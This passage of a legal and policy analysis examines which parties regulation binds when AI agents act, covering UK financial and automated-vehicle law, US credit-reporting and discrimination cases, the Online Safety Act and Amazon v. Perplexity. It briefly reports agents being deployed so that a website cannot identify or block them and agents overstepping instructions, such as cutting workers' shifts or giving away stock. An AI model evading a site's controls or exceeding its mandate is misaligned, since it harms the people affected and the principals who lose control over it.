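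Even then, M's duties would be limited. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation is not authorization, and that the oversight covers only the resilience of the services supplied to financial firms. A designated company must manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. These duties would plainly cover an outage of M's model that stopped payments at twenty banks. If the model ran without interruption but led twenty lenders to reject the same group of customers, M would probably not have breached any of them. The lenders would be responsible, and each might see only a slight change in its own figures.

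Mills identifies this kind of correlated behaviour as a risk that supervision of individual firms can miss. The review suggests that the FCA consider asking the government to extend the regime beyond systemic issues. Until that happens, licensed firms have the duties for bad decisions, and a few of their suppliers have duties for interruptions. Supplier oversight could also become a model for AI regulation outside finance, but in its present form it depends on licensed firms whose contracts show which suppliers matter.

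### A consumer's own agent

The regulatory perimeter is harder to apply when the agent belongs to the customer. Suppose someone in the UK asks a general-purpose assistant what to do with £5,000 in savings. The assistant first explains the difference between a savings account and an investment fund, which is only information. It then asks about the person's age, income and debts and recommends a particular fund, which resembles regulated advice. Finally, it opens an account, transfers the money and invests it in the fund. The assistant's maker may now be arranging an investment, or managing one if the assistant can buy and sell without asking.

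The consumer needs no licence, because managing one's own savings is not a business. The company selling the fund has a licence but did not recommend the fund. The maker of the assistant is therefore the only candidate for authorization as an adviser, but it may regard itself as a software company.

The FCA responded to this on 24 November 2026 with a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that calling oneself a technology provider does not remove the need for authorization. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and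 scale. It expects companies to work out which of their activities need authorization. Some products may need it at launch, while others may come inside the regulatory perimeter as they develop.

This is a sensible reading of a law based on activities, but an assistant's activities can change from one request to the next. Its maker might cross the regulatory perimeter by adding a payment tool in a software update. The maker's position is less clear if it changes nothing and the user connects the assistant to a brokerage account. The maker could argue that it supplied a general tool and the user arranged the investment. Mills observes that tests designed for distinct roles, such as adviser or broker, may work less well when one conversation combines information, advice and action.

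In the review's chart, the perimeter comes under pressure at the consultant stage, two stages before the Senior Managers Regime does. An unlicensed assistant can influence what people do with their money long before anyone lets it act alone. About 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, Mills reports, but few realise that formal routes to compensation will not apply to it.

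There is also a case against requiring licences too early. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and a free assistant may help many of the others. If every maker of a general assistant needed authorization because some users ask about pensions, many would block such questions. Licensed firms reply that the present position is unfair, because they must follow the rules on advice when they make the same personal recommendations.

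Mills does not recommend extending the perimeter now. The review asks the FCA to study the use of general-purpose models within three to six months, or by early January 2027. It also points to the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can set rules for a particular activity without requiring full authorization. This regime would suit a maker whose assistant occasionally gives something close to advice, since the rules could cover the recommendation without regulating the whole company as a financial firm.

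The review proposes a framework for agents that act, in which each agent has a verifiable link to a consumer and a revocable mandate with a defined scope and limits. The FCA plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The review's preferred route for developing the standards is Open Finance, an FCA project on sharing financial data, but it acknowledges that Open Finance may mature more slowly than the use of agents.

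Until then, licensed firms are likely to set the conditions themselves. According to Freshfields, the review predicts that a firm will demand human confirmation at every step if it cannot clearly allocate responsibility for losses caused by an outside agent. This requirement protects the firm and perhaps the customer, but it removes much of the reason for using an agent.

If a consumer downloads free software and runs the agent at home, no business is providing a service, so there is no obvious party to license. Regulators could treat the software's author as a financial firm, as US authorities have sometimes done with money transmission, but that would impose financial rules on people who don't handle anyone's money.

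### What the rules require of bank K

When K received an instruction to pay B's fee from R's account, its duties were to check that the instruction came from R or someone R had authorized, screen it for fraud and money laundering, and carry it out correctly. K would still have been responsible for these checks if its own AI agent or an outside company had performed them. Payment law separately determines who bears the loss if a customer's agent pays the wrong amount.

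V may also need a licence, depending on how its product connects to the bank. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require a company to be authorized to provide an online service that initiates payments, at a customer's request, from an account held with another firm. If V's servers send payment orders directly to K on R's behalf, V may be providing such a service. If R has instead given the agent a company card with a spending limit, V looks more like an ordinary software supplier. Even if V needs a licence for the payment, its decisions about applicants would remain outside financial regulation.

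K could do more about a different error. Suppose B's fee is £30 and a fault makes the recruiting agent pay it once a second for 45 minutes, the length of Knight's failure. R would lose £81,000 in 2,700 payments. K's fraud checks might not stop them, because the payments come from an authorized agent and go to a genuine company. A control like those in the market access rule could limit this agent to £500 an hour, which would stop the payments after 16, or £480. K is well placed to apply such a limit because every payment passes through it.

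The rejected applicant would gain nothing from that control, because the applicant is not K's customer and rejecting someone for a job is not a financial activity.

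## Operators and other parties defined by activity

A law can also bind whoever carries out an activity, whether or not they hold a licence and whatever part they played in building the system. Data protection law binds controllers this way, and US health-privacy law binds contractors that handle patients' records. The regulator doesn't approve these companies in advance and may not know who they are until something goes wrong.

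In the test case, the relevant activities are checking the applicant's record and rejecting the applicant. The United States had rules for both long before AI agents existed. But driving is a better place to start, because lawmakers have worked out in detail what should happen when software takes over from a human driver.

### Who answers for a car that drives itself

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would move responsibility for how an automated car drives from the driver to companies. The Act defines these companies by both licensing and activity. They need the government's approval, but the Act selects them by what they will be responsible for on the road, whether or not they built the car.

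Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government may authorize a vehicle only if it can do this safely and legally in at least some circumstances, and the authorization has to specify where and when. Two kinds of company then come in:

- Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally.
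- A journey with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them.

The self-driving entity and the operator must both be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The government must record the self-driving entity's name in a public register before the authorization can take effect. According to *Liability to Licensing*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the operator would also handle non-driving tasks, such as keeping the vehicle roadworthy. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* acknowledges that one company may hold both roles.

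The Act applies the existing rules for human drivers to automated vehicles. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, had a person been in control. The test disregards the hypothetical driver's state of mind, so nobody has to establish what the software intended, whereas Texas's AI law depends on intent. The government can order the self-driving entity to prevent similar infractions, compensate other road users or pay a penalty.

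The self-driving entity can't easily shift responsibility to a supplier. Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light because a mapping company's server sent it bad data. The Act's definition of a vehicle's equipment includes software, as well as electronic equipment outside the vehicle that interacts with equipment inside it. The server probably falls within that definition, and the self-driving entity is responsible for the infraction whether or not it knew about the fault.

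The one exception is an infraction caused wholly by the operator's failure to meet its own requirements. If the operator's remote staff ignored an alert and left the car blocking a junction, the government might have to pursue the operator alone. But if the software had also chosen a bad place to stop, the self-driving entity would remain answerable, because the operator's failure would not be the only cause.

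Some vehicles will drive themselves only part of the time, with a person in the driving seat whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". This person commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The car may issue a "transition demand", which gives the person a set period to take over, and this immunity ends when that period does. If the person doesn't respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely, and the person keeps the immunity for anything that results from its failure to do so. The user-in-charge remains responsible for tolls, for where they leave the car, and for being fit and qualified to drive.

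The Act also creates an offence that anyone can commit, so a company can't escape the scheme by not applying for approval. A person who uses a vehicle on the road with nobody able to control it, or who causes or permits someone else to, faces up to two years in prison unless the vehicle has an authorized feature switched on and a licensed operator overseeing the journey. The maximum rises to life if the vehicle kills someone. A person who could not reasonably have known the facts has a defence.

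### How much of the Act is in force

In June 2026, the official text showed the whole authorization scheme as not in force. The UK government can't authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, and it only opened a consultation on a draft that month. In the consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver and promises a further consultation on the authorization process. The full regime should follow in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

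A permit scheme for automated passenger services started on 15 May 2026 and allows trials with or without a safety driver. Uber and the British company Wayve didn't use it when they began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the journey. No operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London by then.

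For now, the law binds a driver who didn't write the software and can only react to it. Authority over permits is divided, because the government grants them but needs Transport for London's consent. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends giving Transport for London full power over permits. The Assembly's transport committee had heard of self-driving cars hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and getting in the way of emergency services. These are problems more for the body that manages the city's streets than for a national vehicle regulator.

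Reed and colleagues caution that rules of this type are so specific to one activity that it is hard to draw general conclusions from them. Driving is an unusually easy case because it happens in public, one vehicle performs the act, and extensive traffic law already defines good driving. Anyone who wants to name a responsible company in advance for every kind of agent would lack most of these advantages. For example, when V's agent rejects an applicant, nobody outside R sees it happen.

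### When a background check makes a company a consumer reporting agency

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act dates from 1970, when credit bureaus still kept much of their information on paper. Its main regulated party is the "consumer reporting agency", meaning anyone who, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply consumer reports to others. A consumer report is, roughly, information about a person's credit, character, reputation or way of life that someone uses, or expects to use, to decide on credit, insurance or a job.

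B fits this definition well because it regularly sells criminal records to people who are hiring. It makes no difference whether a recruiter telephones or a software agent sends a query. As a background-check firm, B would struggle to persuade a court that it didn't expect anyone to use its records for hiring.

The act would then require B to follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports. For public records that could keep someone from getting a job, B must either notify the person when it reports them or maintain strict procedures to keep them complete and up to date. Calling a result a "possible match" wouldn't necessarily protect B. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a credit bureau that had flagged people as potential matches to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals by comparing only first and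 last names. The bureau argued that "potential match" was not literally false. The Court held that people could sue if the bureau had sent their reports to businesses, because being labelled a potential terrorist was close enough to being labelled a terrorist.

Two more of the act's rules would have interrupted the test case before the rejection. B may supply a report for hiring only if the employer has certified that it told the applicant about the check, obtained written permission and will follow the rules on rejections. R had never heard of B, so unless R's agent certified this on its behalf, B should have refused the query. R must also give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. The applicant would have seen the words "possible match" and could have objected. After the rejection, R would also have to name B, which is more than Colorado's new AI law clearly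 requires.

These duties apply whether or not anyone understands the AI. The 1970 act comes closer to covering the test case than the newer AI laws do, because it places duties on both the company that sells the record and the employer that relies on it.

### Whether the screening vendor is one too

V's position is less certain. A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to large employers, raises much the same question. Two job applicants who sued in January 2026 allege that Eightfold compiles data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells employers rankings of candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The software allegedly scores each applicant from zero to five, and employers discard low scorers before anyone reads their applications.

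The applicants claim that the scores are consumer reports, so Eightfold owed them the disclosures that any other reporting agency owes. They don't claim that the scores were biased, as the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out. The case moved from a Californian court to a federal one, and in April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems, and that the software analyses information provided by consumers for the employers' internal use.

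The defence is sound for some products. A company that makes spreadsheet software doesn't become a reporting agency when an employer uses the software to sort its own applications. But if Eightfold gathered outside data on applicants, as they allege, its product contains information that neither the applicant nor the employer supplied. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a broad view of the act in a 2024 circular on information that third parties gather about workers. The Trump administration withdrew the circular in May 2025, which leaves applicants in a legal grey area, according to the legal website FindLaw.

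V falls between the spreadsheet and Eightfold as alleged. Most of what V's agent reads comes from the application form, but the agent also fetched a criminal record from outside and drew a conclusion from it. The act's definition covers "resellers", which combine other agencies' information and keep no database of their own. If V's servers regularly collect such records and pass conclusions to employers, V may be a reporting agency, and treating a possible match as a conviction would be hard to reconcile with maximum possible accuracy. V would reply that it only wrote the software, and that R's own agent fetched the record for R. The definition was meant for businesses that trade in files, and it fits less well when the file exists for a few seconds inside a customer's process.

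### When a vendor counts as the employer's agent

US discrimination law mainly binds employers, but the three main federal statutes on discrimination by race or sex, by age, and by disability also count an employer's agent as an employer. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another. The question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether a software vendor can be such an agent.

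Derek Mobley says that employers using screening tools from Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In 2024 the federal court in Northern California rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted the argument that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. The judge distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, which employers also use in hiring but don't delegate decisions to.

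In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim against Workday to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. According to the trade publication HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people, and cited two federal appeals courts that agree. On 22 June the court dismissed part of the latest complaint but kept the claims under California's employment law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the court reasoned that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California.

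All these rulings concern what Mobley may try to prove. The court has not found that Workday was its customers' agent or that its tools discriminated, and an appeals court could reject the agency theory.

If the theory survives, V is an easier case than Workday, because R has set V's product to reject people without review, which very clearly delegates a hiring decision. V would also become a fully regulated party, since the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can enforce these statutes against employers. B probably would not, because it supplied a fact, or something like one, and R never delegated a hiring decision to it.

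The statutes, like Colorado's rules on dividing fault, would help the applicant only with a discrimination claim. Credit-reporting law covers the false record itself and clearly applies to B. Together, the two bodies of law apply to both companies, but each addresses a different wrong.

### One image model, two services

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 shows how an activity-based law can miss services its drafters would probably have wanted to cover. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act covers services where people share content with one another (user-to-user services), services that search more than one website or database (search services), and services that publish pornography. A chatbot is outside the Act if people interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search more than one website or database, and it can't generate pornography.

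In January 2026, people were using the Grok chatbot's account on the social network X to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Grok's developer, xAI, also offers the chatbot as a separate service. Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on 3 February, that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by this standalone version. The Act generally covers images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom could at most examine whether xAI had broken the separate rules on age checks for pornography.

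Whether the Act's duties on illegal content applied would thus depend on which service a person used, even if they made the same image with the same technology. Parliament had written the Act for businesses that carry what users post or find, not for businesses that make the content themselves for one person at a time.

The Information Commissioner's Office had less trouble, and on the same day opened its own investigation into how both X and xAI developed and deployed Grok. Data protection law applies to companies that process personal data, and an image of a real person is personal data wherever somebody makes it. Both laws define their parties by activity, but "processing personal data" depends much less on a company's business model than "user-to-user service" does. The drawback of the broader definition is that it also binds a great many companies that pose no such risk.

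Ministers conceded in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April, lets them extend the Online Safety Act's duties to any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that is. V's recruiting agent would meet that definition if it writes emails to applicants, though ministers could limit the duties to riskier services. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that ministers need secondary legislation to use this power, and that it covers illegal content but not, for example, a chatbot's lawful but dangerous advice on self-harm. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he already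 considers too prescriptive.

The same 2026 act also makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a "nudification tool". That offence is defined by activity too, but the activity is supplying the tool, so it applies whether or not the tool is part of a social network.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then, X had fixed a fault that let users of some accounts see pornography without an age check.

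Agents could make these definitions even harder to apply. A developer may bring a chatbot within the Act by adding a tool that searches several websites, because the chatbot then becomes a search service. An assistant that reads one social network for its owner and summarizes the posts each morning might be neither a search service nor a user-to-user service. The network would still have its duties over the original posts, but the owner would no longer open the page that has its warnings and its button for reporting illegal content.

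## The person or company on whose behalf an agent acts

A law can also regulate an agent's principal, the person or organization the agent acts for. R is the recruiting agent's principal, because the agent looks for workers for R and spends R's money. The AI laws described so far don't bind principals as such. But contract law, payment law and technology companies' terms of service all cover principals, and mostly leave them responsible for the agent's mistakes.

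### The principal, the deployer and the human agent

The principal and the deployer are usually the same company, as in R's case. But when a staffing agency runs the agent for a client, the client is the principal and the agency is the deployer, because the agency sets up the agent and can switch it off. A private person can also be a principal without being a deployer under the AI Act.

The word "principal" comes from the law on human agents, such as estate agents and companies' buyers. That law assumes the agent is a legal person, with duties to the principal and money of its own. Suppose R tells a buyer to spend no more than £10,000 on shelving, and the buyer signs a contract for £50,000. R must pay if it led the seller to believe the buyer had the authority. Otherwise the seller can usually claim from the buyer, because anyone who signs on someone else's behalf implicitly promises that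 they have the authority to do so.

Software can't honor that promise, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. If an AI agent had ordered the shelving, the loss would have to fall on R, on the seller or on a company that supplied the agent.

### When an agent's contract binds its user

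Before modern AI existed, US law had settled that a contract made by a program can bind the person it acts for. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent". Two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. A federal act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Under the uniform act's official commentary, what a person's electronic agent does counts as that person's own act. R would therefore owe B's fee even though nobody at R had heard of B.

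The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 was written with fixed-rule ordering systems in mind, and its provision on mistakes reflects this. An individual who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel the order if the seller's system gave no chance to correct the error. The provision fits poorly when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with such mistakes in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system to take that action. But the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

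Under this rule R would still owe B for one background check at the usual £30, because B had no reason to doubt that R wanted it. In the earlier example of runaway payments, R could probably recover most of the £81,000, because no employer wants 2,700 checks on one applicant and B should have noticed.

It is less clear what B "should have known" if only B's software saw the orders. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in 2020. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading firm's software had sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The majority looked at what the firm's programmer had known and believed when writing the software, found no intention to exploit a mistake, and ruled against Quoine. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. His test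 suits AI agents better because often no programmer has decided in advance what price an agent will accept.

These rules settle who owes the fee. They do nothing for the rejected applicant, who made no contract with R or B.

### How agent makers shift responsibility to users

Grok Bot is an agent from SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the company now behind xAI's Grok chatbot. It can use websites and, since autumn 2026, make phone calls. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes how one user had it negotiate an internet bill. By the user's account, the agent spent about 25 minutes on the phone, turned down three offers of extra services, and saved nearly $500 a year. It asked for approval before accepting the final terms.

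The contract for the product is Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, which Hembree dates to 31 October. Cursor joined SpaceXSI in August, according to SpaceXSI (2026). The terms make the customer the "caller of record" and solely responsible for the agent's calls, including compliance with US telemarketing and call-recording laws. The customer must obtain any necessary consent from the people called and cover the provider's losses if someone brings a claim over a call.

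Other clauses make the customer responsible for everything the agent does, not only its phone calls, "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized". The provider accepts liability only for harm directly caused by its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A human agent's principal could argue that the agent had exceeded its authority, but a Grok Bot customer has given up that argument against the provider, as far as the law allows.

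The provider still keeps considerable control. It can block numbers, end calls and disable actions that it reasonably believes break the law or its rules. The customer can't switch off the announcement that the caller is a virtual assistant. Elon Musk has also promised more than the contract provides. RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026) reports that he said the company would take care of a mistaken purchase by the agent, but gave no details, while company policy makes the user responsible.

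Contracts can also pass responsibility down an agent chain. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers make a company that builds a product on its models liable for what the product's users do. The company must also bind those users to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. If M had similar terms, V would have to bind R to terms that protect M in the same way. The terms would usually cap M's liability to V at twelve months' fees, with exceptions such as fraud and gross negligence. In Shavell's model, this cap would weaken M's reason to take care in the same way as a lack of assets, at least for claims that V brings.

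None of these terms binds a regulator. US telephone law places its duties on whoever makes a call. To identify that party, the Federal Communications Commission has asked who took the steps needed to place the call, or was so involved as to count as having placed it. In 2015 the commission found that users of the app TextMe had sent its text invitations, because they chose the recipients and pressed send. It found that Glide, another app, had sent its own invitations, because it texted users' contacts automatically.

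By this reasoning, a person who tells Grok Bot to call a particular dentist is probably the caller. If the agent chose the numbers itself, SpaceXSI might be the caller, regardless of its contract terms. Grok's latest calling feature avoids most of this uncertainty. According to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*, by 4 December users had to approve each call before it started, and the call could come from the user's own verified number instead of a temporary one.

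### Payments that the principal did not want

Organizations whose systems agents visit also use contracts to make the principal responsible. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require any AI agent on the bank's systems to identify itself, label its traffic, answer truthfully if asked whether it is human, and leave if the bank tells it to. Under these terms, whoever uses the agent is responsible for its actions and errors, even if the agent misread its instructions or exceeded its authority.

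This clause does not specify who bears a financial loss, and the terms preserve the bank's legal duties to its clients. For US consumers, many of those duties come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E. A consumer who promptly reports a stolen card or password loses at most $50, and the bank can't use its terms to remove that protection.

The protection covers only unauthorized transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer gained nothing from it. But if the consumer gave that person a card or password, the person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The US Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) warns that consumers may therefore be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly.

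A consumer whose agent buys the wrong thing seems to lose however a court describes the agent. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer started the transfer, and if the company running the agent started the transfer, the consumer had given that company the password. The consumer's case is much stronger if a criminal took over the agent, because the consumer didn't give the criminal the password.

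The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unknowingly be taking on liability for the mistakes of agents that deal with one another. The warning seems overstated when an agent misunderstands its owner, given the exception for shared passwords. But the bank may have trouble telling that case from fraud, because it sees the same login and the same payment in both.

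Merchants also risk disputes over whether an agent was authorized to buy. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that people often give agents imprecise instructions, so a consumer who regrets a purchase can plausibly argue that the agent had no authority to make it. Large merchants can shift this risk by contract to the platform that runs the payments, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. Having the user approve the conditions of each purchase would prevent many disputes but would make the product less attractive.

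R could not use the consumer rules because they cover only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Its protection would therefore depend largely on its agreement with K.

### Private users under the AI Act

Contracts assign responsibility to private principals, whereas the AI Act exempts them from the deployer's duties. The exemption applies only to personal, non-professional activity, so it would not cover a recruiter at R who used a personal subscription to an assistant to rank applicants.

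Two parents who use a recruiting agent to choose a nanny are probably exempt, although hiring someone is less obviously private than booking a holiday. If they are exempt, nobody has the deployer's duties to assign trained people to oversee the agent, keep its logs or tell applicants about it. The provider still has its own duties. If it offers the agent for recruitment, from December 2027 it must make the agent suitably accurate, design it so that a person can oversee it, and monitor its performance after the sale.

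The exemption avoids obvious overreach, since few families could run a monitoring programme. But families mostly can't compensate for a product's weaknesses with their own procedures, as a careful business can, so the provider would have to build the precautions into the product. For example, it could have the agent ask the parents before rejecting anyone over a criminal record.

Data protection law divides responsibility in a similar way. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities but, according to its preamble, still applies to companies that provide the means of processing data for those activities.

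### Telling people whom the agent acts for

Even when an agent's user is a private person, Article 50 of the AI Act gives some protection to the people the agent deals with. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The article does not require the agent to name its principal. Under the Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026, an agent should reportedly also disclose whom it acts for. This would help a dentist's receptionist, who needs to know both that the caller is a machine and whose appointment to book. But like the Commission's other guidelines, these are not binding.

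The article also protects only human beings, so it does not cover a query from V's agent to B's. Yet B particularly needs to know who is asking, because US credit-reporting law requires it to obtain a certification from the employer, and it can't do that if it can't identify the employer. Technical identifiers could link an agent to its principal, but the Act doesn't require them here.

### Whether a website can turn away a user's agent

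A principal can authorize an agent to use the principal's own account, but whether that authorization is enough when the website's owner objects is less clear. This is the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user.

The assistant sends screenshots of the browser from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to send the signal that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's store while the case continued, but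 the appeals court suspended the order before it took lasting effect.

Amazon had a helpful precedent from 2016. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had sided with Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media contacts on one page. The court held that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

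The same court nevertheless lifted the order against Perplexity on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) wrote for the panel that the hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it could not be the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity had not accessed Amazon either, because its servers communicated with the user's browser and never directly with Amazon's servers. That left the user as the one who had accessed Amazon. In the Facebook case, the court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether it had permission.

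The panel was also cautious because the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Another reason was that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

Smith limited the ruling to what "access" means on this evidence, at an early stage of the case. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does, and whether a company with more control over its agent might be accessing a website itself. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

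Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. That evidence could matter a great deal because the panel's reasoning depended on how the servers communicated.

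Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords held in secure storage without seeing them. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly apt, but a delivery app sells its own service to many diners, while a shopping agent uses an account that already belongs to the customer.

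For now, a user in the Ninth Circuit can probably send an agent like Perplexity's to a website whose owner objects without making the agent's maker liable for hacking. The owner can still forbid agents in the site's terms and try to block them. Agents that run in the cloud are a harder case. The Grok Bot terms provide for browser sessions and passwords to stay in a cloud environment, so the provider's computers may contact the website directly. A court could find that the provider, rather than the customer, is accessing the site, even though the provider's contract makes the customer responsible for everything the agent does there.

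## Where an agent falls between the definitions

Each definition of a regulated party describes something a person or company does, such as selling a system, using it, carrying on a licensed activity or instructing an agent. An agent can cause harm when nobody has done any of these things, or when somebody has but cannot perform the resulting duty.

### Three assumptions in the AI Act

*Regulating AI Agents* identifies three assumptions behind the AI Act: that an AI system has a clear boundary when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility can be divided among the people and companies involved according to distinct roles. The paper describes these assumptions as workable for many conventional systems but "brittle" for agents.

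A program that only scores CVs satisfies all three, but V's recruiting agent does not. Its boundary moved when it called on B's agent, its risks depend on which outside services it finds, and neither R nor V had given B a role.

The paper's best illustration of unstable risks comes from Anthropic, which had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. An improved version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An assessment in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the Journal.

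### No one chose the purpose

Schnurr describes a provider that adds planning and outside tools to a general assistant, which it does not sell for high-risk uses. A customer connects the assistant to the customer's internal systems, and the assistant starts doing work that contributes to a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that.

For example, a warehouse manager at R might ask an office agent to reduce overtime. The agent reads the shift records, works out who packs slowly and gives those people fewer shifts. Although the manager asked only for less overtime, the agent is allocating work based on individual behaviour, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use.

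The intended purpose element fails here. The manager did not knowingly change the agent's purpose, so it is doubtful that R became its provider under Article 25. The agent itself cannot be a provider. R is still a deployer, but the duties in Article 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour, and leaves open how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organization in which it acts.

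People can also drift into a high-risk use without an autonomous agent. In another of Schnurr's examples, university teachers use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade students' work by hand against those answers. A mistake in a sample answer could lower marks across the whole class, but it is unclear whether the assistant is being used to evaluate students. The new use also can't be compared with an earlier conformity assessment, because a general assistant that was never high-risk has not had one.

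### Harm between separately controlled systems

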